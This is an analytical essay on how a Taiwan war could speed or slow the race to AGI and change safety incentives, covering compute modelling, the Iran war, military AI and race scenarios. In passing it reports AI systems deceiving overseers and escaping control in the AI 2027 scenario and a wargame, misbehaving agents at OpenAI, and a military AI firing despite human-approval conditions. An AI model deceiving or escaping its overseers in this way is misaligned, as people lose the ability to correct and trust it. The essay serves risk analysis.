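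The formula s = L / e supports the first part of this, because a leader can be more cautious when its lead is longer. But the United States has to get such a lead and keep it, and its present lead is probably a matter of months. Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Spies could eliminate the rest of that lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach only the second or third of five security levels, and stopping the most capable states requires the fifth. Aschenbrenner agrees that security is poor and wants Washington to lock down the laboratories.

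The government also has to be willing to use its lead to pause. In September 2026 Trump agreed with Xi to share information on AI dangers, but then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay there. Aschenbrenner wants a lead so that the United States can pause, but Trump gave the lead as a reason not to. Pausing also shrinks the lead. A six-month pause would cut an eight-month lead to two months, and the next safety problem would then arise in a close race.

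If the United States does get a long lead and is willing to use it, China has more to fear from waiting and, on the logic of preventive war, more reason to attack. To keep both dangers low, the lead must be long enough for the safety work but too short to justify a war. Whether any lead meets both conditions depends on how quickly it turns into military power.

In the earlier example in which war destroys a fifth of what is at stake, China has reason to attack once it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than 25 percentage points. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that making AGI safe takes a six-month pause. If each month of American lead lowers China's chance by one point, a lead of between six and 25 months allows for the pause without giving China reason to attack. If each month lowers it by five points, China has reason to attack once the lead passes five months, which is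 too short for the pause.

Aschenbrenner's own assumptions point towards the second case. He argues that a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence would mean complete dominance, and that even a few months might be decisive. He accepts that the incentives to strike first would be "tremendous" and worries that AGI and an invasion of Taiwan could come at about the same time. Rendall and colleagues object that his plan assumes the United States can reach superintelligence without China starting a preventive war. The proposed deal doesn't fully answer this objection, because Washington would offer it only once its victory was clear, and the most dangerous period for Taiwan could come before then.

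A safe range is more likely if AI turns into military power slowly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that dominance might require a lead of many AI generations rather than one, and Fearon expects nuclear deterrence to survive AGI. If they are right, the United States could hold a useful lead without threatening China's survival, though perhaps not without threatening its hopes of taking Taiwan. But coming second would also be less disastrous for the United States, which weakens the case for racing.

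Hiding the lead would keep China from reacting only if the secret held, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that a project of this size could stay secret. If China suspected a hidden lead, it might overestimate how long it was. Secrecy would also prevent outside experts from checking whether the pause had made the system safe.

Reducing hostility would widen the range of leads that are long enough for safety but too short to provoke an attack. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, halving enmity halves the lead needed for a given level of safety. If believable American promises also cut China's expected loss from five points a month to two, an attack would become worthwhile only after the lead passed twelve and a half months, which leaves room for a six-month pause. Such promises would still face the obstacles that Patell and Guest describe.

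## Whether war would halt AI development or militarise it

A war between the United States and China over Taiwan could affect AI development in four ways:

- It could stop work on AGI for good.
- It could delay AGI by cutting off chips, money or people.
- It could redirect researchers and computing power to military uses.
- It could change how carefully developers build and test their systems.

A war could both slow AI development and militarise it. It might delay AGI by three years and also leave its developers less careful when they built it. People who expect a war to halt AI are usually thinking of the chips that would be lost, while those who expect it to militarise AI are thinking of how governments would use the chips that remained.

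A permanent stop is the least likely of the four. Engineers would still know how to train large models, data centres would still have their chips, and factories outside Taiwan could make more. Stopping AGI for good would probably take a nuclear war that wrecked industry in both countries, or a lasting agreement not to build it.

### What would happen to the chips

Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, points out in Fortune (2023) that TSMC's factories could shut down without anyone attacking them, because they rely on imported gases, chemicals and spare parts. A missile would do more lasting damage. Tom's Hardware reports that a researcher at Hsinchu Science Park, where TSMC has six large factories, suggested a single hit there could cut world output by 6% to 10% and stop iPhone production for several years. The output estimate looks too high for one missile, since Bloomberg Economics put the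 cost of an entire war at 9.6% of world output.

Chips already in data centres would keep working, but the stock would stop growing. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that Nvidia's capacity to supply leading chips has doubled every ten months. If the world's total AI compute were growing at that rate and a war stopped all new supply, after ten months the world would have half the compute it would otherwise have had, and after 20 months a quarter. It would still have roughly as much as on the day the war began, so developers could keep running and training models of about the same size.

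Old chips would gradually go out of use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, gives an AI chip a life of only a few years. But the stock has grown so fast that most of it is new. If every chip lasted exactly four years, a 20-month halt would remove about 11% of the stock, and a halt of a little over three years would remove half. Owners could probably use chips for longer, since they often retire a chip because a better one has come out, which would not happen during a war.

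Estimates of how long the shortage would last vary widely. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites a report's estimate that other firms would take 20 months to catch up with TSMC. It also cites a prediction, made in a discussion, that world microprocessor production would fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years.

Neither figure is a good guide to AI chips. Catching up with TSMC's technology is different from replacing its output, which requires factories. A chip plant typically takes three to five years to build, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The 15-year figure dates from 2022, before TSMC was making chips in Arizona, and is based on the assumption that other countries would have to rebuild engineering skills as well as factories and tools. It also covers every kind of processor, whereas AI companies could outbid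 car and phone makers for the remaining supply. If the war destroyed the plants, three to five years seems a reasonable guess for how long the worst of the shortage would last, but it could last much longer if Taiwan's engineers were trapped or killed.

There is little newer modelling to settle the question. The forum post calls for some, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that forecasters estimate how AGI timelines would change under different strategic scenarios. Most forecasts still give a single date or range of dates and assume that no such event occurs.

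### How far less compute would slow AI

The closest thing to a model of a wartime compute shortage is *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), which models a peacetime slowdown. It measures progress by an AI agent's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do software tasks that the agent completes half the time. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while developers' compute use also grew at a steady rate.

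In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, A. Researchers improve A by running experiments, which use compute, E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which algorithms improve. A larger β means new ideas get harder to find more quickly, and a larger λ means extra compute helps more. In the long run, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving compute's growth rate also halves the time horizon's.

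Whitfill and colleagues then applied OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. If it has to succeed 80% of the time, it arrives seven years later than the past trend suggests. A modest slowdown can therefore cause a long delay if AGI is still several doublings away.

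A war that froze compute would slow progress more. In the equation, algorithms would still improve, but by a smaller percentage each year. Suppose that β is 1 and that efficiency was growing 3.5-fold a year before the war, roughly the rate Whitfill and colleagues estimate. With the compute for experiments frozen, algorithms would take two years to improve 3.5-fold. After three years they would be about 4.8 times as efficient as before the war, instead of 43 times.

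This may exaggerate how much algorithms depend on compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates how many past innovations researchers could have found under a strict compute limit. A cap of eight Nvidia H100 chips, or of the compute that trained the 2019 model GPT-2, would have ruled out only about half. Showing that an idea works in a very large model takes more compute than finding it, so a freeze would still slow progress, though perhaps less than the equation implies. Whitfill and colleagues also exclude by assumption a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI without needing more chips. If AI were close to that point when war broke out, losing Taiwan might do little to slow it.

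The largest project could also keep growing while the world's total compute stood still. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that big AI companies can sustain growth for a time by taking a larger share of existing chips, and a government at war could order this. Suppose a national project starts with 10% of the world's AI compute and takes over enough data centres to hold 50%. Its compute would grow fivefold, which ordinarily takes 23 months, so the gain would more than make up for a 20-month halt. The project would lose some of that gain because it is harder to train one model on chips scattered across the country. Still, a chip shortage could delay most developers without delaying the one most likely to build AGI.

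It is unclear which country a Taiwan conflict would favour. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that the United States might keep much of its advantage, because China also depends on Taiwan and on foreign chips that Washington would stop selling. Chinese factories would probably survive unless someone bombed them, but they make worse chips. If a blockade ended in a settlement, however, Washington might agree to loosen its export controls, especially if the president did not think AGI was coming. Chinese AI could then have more compute than before the crisis.

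### What the Iran war did to AI

The closest real case is the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz mostly stopped, which cut off about 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas and a third of its helium, which chipmakers need. Iran also struck Oracle and Amazon Web Services data centres in the Gulf.

Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (April 2026) examined what would happen if the Strait of Hormuz stayed closed for many more months, and concluded that the war would not matter very much to AI unless it escalated dramatically. Gas prices in Europe and Asia had risen by about 70%, but TSMC spent less than 3% of its revenue on electricity. Power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten its factories. AI chips are so profitable that their makers could also outbid other users of helium.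 The United States, where most AI data centres are, produces more gas than it burns, and gas prices there had hardly moved.

That forecast has held up so far. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the strait was still effectively under blockade in late November. By then Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, and TSMC was days away from starting to build its fifth factory in Arizona. OpenAI paused its training runs twice, but to deal with its own misbehaving agents, not because it had run out of chips.

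The strikes on data centres did limited harm to AI. The sites were not AI data centres, although the attacks on Amazon's interrupted its service. Iran's Revolutionary Guards also threatened Stargate UAE, a huge complex under construction for OpenAI. Epoch AI doubted the Gulf would ever have hosted more than about a tenth of the world's AI data centres, and thought other regions could eventually take over cancelled projects. It was more concerned about Gulf investment in AI, which is worth tens of billions of dollars a year, but total spending on AI may soon exceed $1 trillion a year.

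A Taiwan war would do far more damage than the Iran war because it would disrupt chip manufacturing, the one part of the supply chain that the Iran war left alone. Taiwan gets a large share of its electricity from gas. TSMC can pay ten times the usual price for it, but tanker owners won't send a ship through a Chinese blockade at any price if they think the navy will seize it. AI companies' ability to outbid other buyers for chips also won't help them if nobody is making any.

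War might also reduce funding for AI. The Institute for Economics and Peace estimates that a blockade alone of Taiwan would cost the world economy $2.7 trillion and cut output by 2.8% in the first year. Borrowing and the profits of a few American technology companies fund most AI data centres, and a deep recession would reduce both. A government that thought AI would decide the war might replace the lost funding, but it would then want a say in how companies spent it.

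### What governments do with technology in wartime

The atomic bomb is the usual example of a war speeding up a dangerous technology. The US Army took over the American programme in 1942 and exploded the first bomb in July 1945, after spending about $2 billion. In peacetime it would have been hard to persuade Congress to pay for new towns and factories based on an untested theory. The programme also relied partly on existing stocks, as an AI project might in a Taiwan war. A Belgian mining company had shipped more than a thousand tons of rich uranium ore from the Congo to New York in 1940, before the Army had any use for it.

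The Manhattan Project is a poor guide to what usually happens, because people remember the programme that succeeded. The German army decided in 1942 that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and gave up control of the research. The German invasion of 1941 interrupted Soviet nuclear work altogether. Wars also suspend civilian technologies that the armed forces don't need. The BBC, for example, shut down its new television service in September 1939 and didn't restart it until 1946.

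Whether a war sped up work on AGI would therefore depend on whether leaders believed that AGI was possible, that it would arrive in time to matter and that they could still get the chips. If China won in three days, as it hoped, the war would be over long before a crash programme produced anything. A long war, or a bitter standoff after a short one, would leave more time. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* raises the possibility that leaders who had ignored AGI might start to take it seriously during the fighting. It predicts that this would lead to secret national projects, attacks on chip plants and data centres, and little room for safety research, although enough sabotage by both sides could delay AGI considerably.

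Leaders who did not believe in AGI would probably spend the money on weapons that were immediately useful. The war in Ukraine has rapidly produced huge numbers of cheap drones, and work on stopping them has been just as rapid. According to the Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, jamming and false navigation signals had made drones less effective from late summer 2024, and Ukrainian forces went back to steering some of them by wire. Drones that can choose their own targets need no link to a pilot, so jamming makes them more attractive. The Belfer Center expected fully autonomous weapons suited to defending Taiwan to take at least five more years to mature.

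Such weapons could be dangerous, but they don't obviously bring AGI closer. A drone has to run its software on board, with a small chip and a battery, while a leading AI model needs a data centre. War could even slow AGI down by moving engineers from work on general intelligence to tasks such as teaching drones to recognise tanks.

The Iran war shows a third use, closer to the AI companies' main work. O'Connor reports that American forces used the Maven Smart System, a software platform that helps commanders find and choose targets, to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. Nine months later the United States had still not won. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, thinks leaders confused the speed and scale of their strikes with victory. The errors could also be terrible. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow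 over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that, after a deadly strike on a school in Minab, a Ukrainian drone developer warned of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

Armed forces that use general-purpose models want better ones, so their demand supports the race to AGI. By June 2026, 1.5 million people a day were using GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform, up from 80,000 when it opened in December 2025, according to The Decoder. Most armed forces will not want to train an AGI, but their contracts help fund the companies that do.

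Military use also gives an unsafe system more ways to cause harm. Rendall and colleagues warn that faster military AI leaves leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and that some governments might let AI control the launch of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, known as "dead hand", to retaliate if its leaders were killed. Several countries have promised that people will keep control of such decisions, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep that promise, particularly a weaker one that was losing a war.

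### How war would change safety work

A government at war would be in more of a hurry to deploy AI. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, doubling the enmity between two teams halves the level of safety that the leader can maintain while staying ahead, and few things increase enmity as much as combat deaths. Officials could also weigh the risk of deploying an untested system against the certain loss of ships and men that week, which would make the longest tests the hardest to justify.

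Secrecy would make mistakes harder to catch. In 2026 the public learned of failures by OpenAI's agents largely because the company disclosed them, and a wartime project would probably classify such reports. The physicist Richard Feynman, who worked on the atomic bomb, recalled that the Army had not told staff at the Oak Ridge uranium plant what the uranium was for, so they did not know that too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction. Scientists at Los Alamos had to insist that the Army let them explain. But secrecy could also keep a dangerous model from being stolen, which would leave fewer people able to misuse it.

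State control could make AI development easier or harder to stop. A government could merge rival companies into one project, which would end the race between them, and could order everyone to stop if a test went badly. But the project would answer to fewer outsiders, and the people in charge would be trying to win a war. Such projects are hard to stop once they have started. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb. When it became clear in late 1944 that Germany did not have one, Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist known to have left for that reason.

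Despite the hurry, the Manhattan Project's physicists took some dangers seriously, including the risk of igniting the atmosphere. But they could calculate that risk largely with known physics. Nobody can yet do a similar calculation for an AI system, so safety depends much more on patient testing and on people being willing to act on the results.

War would do the most damage to contact between the United States and China. The two countries agreed in September 2026 to share information about AI dangers, but neither would probably tell an enemy that its best model had stopped following instructions. Inspectors could not visit data centres that the other side wanted to bomb. If an out-of-control AI system shut down a country's power grid, its government could easily mistake the accident for an attack.

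The Department of War's 2026 AI strategy is evidence of what defence officials ask of AI companies when they feel hurried. In the strategy, which he signed on 9 January, Hegseth told officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He also told them to weigh risks "as if we were at war" and to have the latest models in use within 30 days of public release. The strategy lists testing and certification rules among possible "blockers" and creates a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by law. The Decoder reports that the navy has since adopted the same view of speed and alignment.

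The strategy is unusually direct evidence that military officials are willing to trade caution for speed, although it does not define alignment and is mainly about using existing models rather than building AGI. Hegseth signed it seven weeks before the Iran war began, so the pressure to move fast does not depend on a war. A war with China would probably add to it.

The strategy also requires contracts to allow "any lawful use" of a company's AI. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, arguing that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons. In response, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic says has cost it billions of dollars. By September, 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved to other suppliers, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic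 researcher* (Constantin, 2026).

American courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August a federal judge in California found that a parallel measure under another law was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's decision by two votes to one. The majority took seriously the possibility that "overly constrained" models might shut down and cause military operations to fail (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). It also thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would change Claude's design to make it refuse certain tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

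This case is mostly about misuse and only partly about alignment. A model that helps with surveillance on request may be under perfect control. But the court was worried that the model could decline a task and that its developer could alter or stop it, and a developer might want both of those features if a system started to misbehave. The case also shows other companies that a supplier with stricter limits can lose its military business to one with looser limits. A war would make that threat more serious, because a government could invoke emergency powers as well as cancel contracts.

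Soldiers have their own reasons to want reliable AI, since a weapon they can't control is as dangerous to them as to the enemy. The Belfer Center expected American leaders to keep autonomous weapons out of most roles in a blockade, because the weapons could cause escalation and nobody can fully explain how the models reach their decisions. However, that forecast came before the January strategy. It is also far harder for a commander to check whether an AGI is hiding its aims than whether a drone hits its target.

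### Whether a war would buy time

Some people who fear unsafe AGI might see one benefit in the destruction of Taiwan's chip plants. If developers could not train larger models for several years, researchers could use their existing chips to study current models, and would know more about alignment before anyone built AGI.

This is right if safety research continues at a high enough rate during the delay. Suppose AGI would have arrived after five years of peace and a war delays it by 20 months. Safety researchers then have 80 months instead of 60, so they get more done in total if they maintain more than 75% of their peacetime monthly output. A longer delay lowers that threshold.

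| Delay caused by the war | Total time before AGI | Share of peacetime output needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 20 months | 6 years 8 months | 75% |
| 5 years | 10 years | 50% |
| 15 years | 20 years | 25% |

Safety research might well fall below 75% in a war if governments took over the data centres and drafted the researchers, but it seems less likely to stay below 25% for twenty years. So the argument is quite strong for a very long delay but weak for a short one.

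The extra time might also be less useful than the same amount of time in peacetime. Researchers would spend it on pre-war models, and some problems may only appear in more capable systems. When new chips arrived, developers could combine them with several years of improvements in algorithms, and AI might then advance faster than it had before the war. That would leave less time to test each new generation when testing mattered most.

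A war might also make it harder to slow AI development later. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues in its notes that governments could monitor AI chip production fairly easily because the supply chain is narrow and specialised. After losing access to Taiwan's chip production, the United States and China would each try to build a complete supply chain at home. Inspectors would then have more factories to watch, in countries with more reason to keep them out.

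On the other hand, wars sometimes frighten governments into agreeing on limits. The gas attacks of the First World War helped bring about the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons, though countries went on making them. If AI caused a disaster during a Taiwan war, the survivors might be more willing to accept inspections. But the disaster would have to be bad enough to change minds and small enough to recover from, and it would be unwise to count on that.

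### When war makes unsafe AGI more likely

The effect of a war on the chance of unsafe AGI by a given date depends on two things, whether AGI arrives by then and how likely it is to be unsafe if it does:

P(unsafe AGI | war) = P(AGI | war) × P(unsafe | AGI and war)

Suppose that in peacetime AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 25% chance of being unsafe if it does, which gives a 20% chance of unsafe AGI by 2040. If a war cuts the chance of AGI by that date to 60%, it makes unsafe AGI less likely unless it also raises the chance that AGI is unsafe to a third or more. These numbers are invented, but they show that a war can make AGI much more dangerous if it arrives and still make unsafe AGI less likely by a particular date.

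A war is most likely to reduce the danger from unsafe AI if it destroys the chip plants while AGI is still many years away, and if leaders on both sides care more about drones than about AGI. AGI would then be delayed for a long time, and nobody would be putting the remaining compute into a crash programme to build it. Heavy damage to data centres in both countries would have a similar effect, though it would do appalling harm.

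A war is most likely to increase the danger from unsafe AI if AGI is only a year or two away. Losing Taiwan's chips would then barely delay the leading developers, but fear would still make their work more hasty and less safe. A blockade that ended without destroying the factories could also increase the danger. Chip supplies would recover within months, but both governments, alarmed by the blockade, might decide that they must not come second in AI.

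The effect of a war on AI risk also depends on the date considered. If a war in 2028 destroyed the chip plants, it would probably reduce the chance of unsafe AGI by 2032, because the chip shortage would still be severe. By 2045 the plants would have been rebuilt, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders likewise treat most wartime delays as temporary in their forecast to 2100. Hostility between the two countries could easily outlast the shortage. Unless the war led to an agreement on AI, less careful development would then add more risk than the delay removed, and the long-run danger would probably be higher than if there had been no war.

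## Scenarios in which both happen

A Taiwan war and unsafe AGI could both happen in several ways. A growing American lead in AI might provoke China to attack. A war begun for other reasons might convince leaders that they needed AGI. A military AI system might start a war by mistake. Or a war might leave the two countries level in AI, so that neither could slow down without falling behind. Each scenario depends on a series of decisions, and a different decision at any step could prevent it.

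### Why a detailed story seems likelier than it is

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some of the 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked the others to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The second group's estimates were about three times as high. That can't be right, because whenever both events happen, the two countries suspend relations.

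Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the break in relations, which made the break easier to picture. Each added detail can likewise make a story about Taiwan and AGI easier to picture while making it less probable. If a story has five steps and each has a 70% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has a 17% chance. Adding a vivid sixth step, also at 70%, lowers that to 12%.

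Each of the stories below is unlikely, but the overall danger is not necessarily small, because the probabilities of different routes add up. Ten mutually exclusive routes at 1% each total 10%. A story also becomes less likely with each added detail. These stories are therefore more useful for finding the decisions that matter than for judging the odds.

### A growing American lead provokes an attack

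*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known scenario of an AI race, contains most of the elements of the joint risk. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, races a Chinese one, DeepCent. By mid-2026 China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, and some Communist Party officials suggest blockading or invading Taiwan to remove the West's advantage in chips. China's leader instead brings the country's AI researchers together under DeepCent. In early 2027 Chinese spies steal an American model, the United States retaliates with cyberattacks, and both countries move forces around Taiwan.

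By August 2027 China is two months behind and has 10% of the world's compute, while American companies have 70%. New export controls are likely to widen the gap. Chinese doves want to steal another model, while hawks want to move against Taiwan, which still makes more than 80% of American AI chips. China also asks about an arms control treaty, but the Americans aren't interested.

China doesn't attack in either of the two endings of *AI 2027*. In one, the Americans keep using a model that shows signs of deceiving them, and its successors eventually kill almost everyone. In the other, they slow down and rebuild the model, and the two countries later sign a treaty. *AI 2027* supplies a motive for a Taiwan war and a path to unsafe AGI but never combines them. A scenario with both would branch off at the point where the Chinese hawks argue for an attack, and they would prevail.

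| Step | Decision that could break the chain |
|---|---|
| The American lead grows and Washington tightens chip controls | Washington could accept China's offer to negotiate |
| Chinese leaders decide that they will soon be too far behind to catch up | They could rely on theft, or on their own chip industry |
| China blockades or invades Taiwan | Beijing could start with a quarantine and end it in talks, if neither navy fires |
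| Both governments put their remaining chips into a rush to AGI | Either could keep the chips for drones or the civilian economy |
| Engineers find signs that a leading model is deceiving them | Whoever controls the project could stop using the model |

In *AI 2027*, the final decision falls to a committee of ten, which votes 6–4 to carry on in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so two people changing their minds decides whether humanity survives. In *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, a forum post that borrows OpenBrain from *AI 2027*, China invades Taiwan and TSMC's engineers destroy their own factory. The US president then limits the share of chips that OpenBrain may keep for itself, so AI slows down instead of speeding up.

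In *AI 2027*, China comes closest to attacking in the ending where the US slows down for safety. The US protects its position by giving OpenBrain the compute of its American rivals, which leaves OpenBrain with five times as much as China's DeepCent. Chinese leaders fear that they will never catch up, and consider going to war unless both sides slow down. A US slowdown is much less reassuring to China if the US uses it to concentrate compute.

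TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session of the role-playing game Intelligence Rising that followed some of the same steps. The players, who met in Paris, were 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The team playing the United States blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan. The teams continued to prioritize spending on more capable AI over safety research. In the game's 2027, one team deployed a powerful model without being sure it was safe, and the model escaped human control and wiped out humanity.

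TIME doesn't report that China invaded, so this game may also have reached unsafe AGI without a war. It also isn't evidence that export controls make an invasion more likely, because the moderator supplied that link. The game's designers expect powerful AI to arrive within a few years and to be very dangerous, and they wrote those beliefs into the rules. The players' choices are more informative. They raced even after the moderator warned them that, without safety research, a catastrophe was only a matter of time, although they were playing for an afternoon with nobody's life at stake.

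The first step of this chain is also a problem because it requires a growing American lead that Beijing can see, but the real lead has appeared to narrow since May 2026. China therefore has less reason to panic at present than it does in the fictional scenario. The lead could start to grow again, particularly if AI takes over more of the work of improving AI.

### A war over something else draws attention to AGI

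China could attack Taiwan for reasons unrelated to AGI, and *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* lists several. The Chinese military reportedly aims to be ready for a Taiwan conflict by 2027, its centenary. Slower growth and an ageing population may weaken China later. Xi Jinping is in his seventies and might want to take the island in his lifetime. *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* adds that the war with Iran has created an opportunity by tying down American forces and drawing missile defences from South Korea to the Gulf. Chinese leaders could still stop this sequence of events by deciding to wait, as they have for decades.

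If war did break out, leaders would next have to realise during the fighting how much AGI could matter, and a cyberattack might show them. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* predicts that hacking will be among the first AI skills that matter in geopolitics. Suppose an AI system shut down a port's computers in an hour after human teams had failed for weeks. A president might see only a good cyberweapon and order more of them, or might ask what the next model could do and whether the enemy would have it first.

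China's leaders may already have some expertise on AGI to draw on. *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI* translates an article in which two authors at China's National Defense University, which trains the country's most senior commanders, describe how AGI would change war. The article appeared in the Chinese military's newspaper in January 2025. A few officers writing about AGI is far from a national programme, but it means that someone could brief the leadership within days, so this step would take less time than it might seem.

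The governments could then take over their AI companies and race, or sabotage each other's AI so heavily that AGI came much later, which would keep the war from leading to unsafe AI. A less destructive way to do that would be to keep one channel open for warnings about AI accidents. The channel would have to be working before the war, since neither government would be likely to trust a new one once the fighting had started.

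This route seems more plausible than the previous one because Chinese leaders would go to war for reasons they already have, and would need to believe in AGI only after seeing what AI could do. Its weak point is timing, because the leading developers would need enough chips to reach AGI while the two governments were still enemies.

### A military AI system fails during a crisis

Jacquelyn Schneider runs wargames about AI and military crises at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, which Vox published in 2026, describes one from the inside. The reporter and a group of congressional staff and China specialists played senior Chinese generals advising Xi. The story ran as follows:

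1. The United States announced new missiles for Taiwan, and both countries sent ships to the area for exercises. Either could have kept its fleet at a distance.
2. A Chinese commander asked to switch on an AI system that coordinated the defences of every ship in the region. It had reached 95% accuracy in tests, but nobody had used it in combat. The players could have refused. They agreed, on condition that a human gave the final order to fire.
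3. The system malfunctioned a few days later and killed Americans on a US ship. Beijing could have admitted the error at once and switched the system off.
4. American ships began joint patrols with Taiwan's navy, and Trump came close to declaring an alliance and basing troops on the island. Washington could have treated the attack as an accident.

The game stopped on the brink of war. For the scenario to lead to unsafe AGI, the crisis would have to become a war, and the war would have to push both governments into rushing AGI. The second step is doubtful. A system that defends ships is not an AGI, and a war that began with an AI failure might make leaders more cautious about AI, though they might instead blame the particular system and demand a better one.

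Every group in the game insisted on human approval, but the script had the system malfunction and fire anyway. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) used a similar game, played from the American side by 214 national security experts in 48 teams. Whatever the teams recommended, the president in the game used a new AI weapon, which killed members of China's maritime militia. Because these events were scripted, neither game can show how often such systems fail or whether human approval would stop them.

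The American version gives evidence about how people decide, because the researchers varied the story at random. They told some teams that the weapon was highly accurate and others that it was less so, and they also varied how well its crew had trained. Neither change had a detectable effect on the teams' choices, although 48 teams are too few to rule out a small effect. After the accident, the teams' responses depended on whether China tried to escalate or to keep things as they were. Experts may therefore be poor at adjusting to a weapon's reliability beforehand, and the other side's reaction may matter more than the accident.

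In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, which caused a serious diplomatic crisis but no fighting. Relations were friendlier then, and China's military was much weaker. Both countries also had time to think, which faster weapons could take away. Stephen Herzog, who studies nuclear weapons, described to Vox a scenario in which an American long-range missile fails on launch and an AI system orders a submarine just off the Chinese coast to hit the target instead. China would then have seconds rather than minutes to work out whether the attack was nuclear.

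Automated systems in rival fleets could also react to each other, much as trading programs did in the "flash crash" of 2010, when they helped drive the Dow Jones share index down by nearly 9% within minutes. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* finds that ignorance of a rival's algorithms makes escalation more likely only once fighting has begun. On that view, AI systems are more likely to turn a skirmish into a much larger conflict than to start a war.

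Real human control could stop this sequence of events. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch. The Chinese military's newspaper regularly promises that human commanders will keep the final authority, though Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders*, suspects that this promise is getting harder to keep. Human approval is also a weaker safeguard when an officer has ten seconds to decide and only an AI system's account of what is happening, because the officer will usually accept that account.

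### War leaves neither side with a lead to spend

In the remaining route, the war itself removes the room for caution. A commenter on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* points out that China could end up with about as much compute as the United States by cutting off the US supply of chips from Taiwan. If either side then found that its best model was misaligned, it could not pause to fix it without falling behind. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives a more extreme result, in which a leader with no advantage over its rivals takes no safety precautions at all.

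*Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, another forum post, simulates this with figures from *AI 2027*. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) In May 2025 OpenBrain performs 6.4 × 10²⁶ operations a month, about nine times as many as DeepCent. OpenBrain's compute grows 3.4-fold a year and DeepCent's fivefold. The simulation then assumes that:

- an invasion of Taiwan cuts OpenBrain's supply of new compute by a factor of 18
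- Washington immediately gives OpenBrain its American rivals' compute, multiplying its total by 2.5
- China merges its own AI projects in May 2026, which multiplies DeepCent's total by 2.5
- China steals OpenBrain's best model in January 2027 and so catches up with its research

The results depend on how much compute matters to research. In one version, the speed of progress rises with the square root of compute, so four times the compute only doubles the speed. The American lead then shrinks to three months if China invades in March 2026, or eight months if it invades in November. Without the theft, the United States stays ahead. In the other version, the speed of progress is proportional to compute. The two projects then reach equal total progress after 37 months with a March invasion and 41 months with a November one, both in 2028. The post concludes that a March invasion would make a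 careful American slowdown impossible or nearly so.

The simulation takes its figures from a scenario published in April 2025, so its reasoning is more useful now than its dates. Its most questionable assumption is that China's DeepCent would keep increasing its compute fivefold a year, even though both countries would, according to the post, have to rely on domestic chips. With a November 2026 invasion, the post's formulas give the two projects equal monthly compute in December 2027. If the war also halved China's supply of new compute, that date would slip to about the middle of 2028, and if it cut the supply to a tenth, to early 2030. So a war might produce equality before AGI or long after it, depending on how many chips Chinese factories could make.

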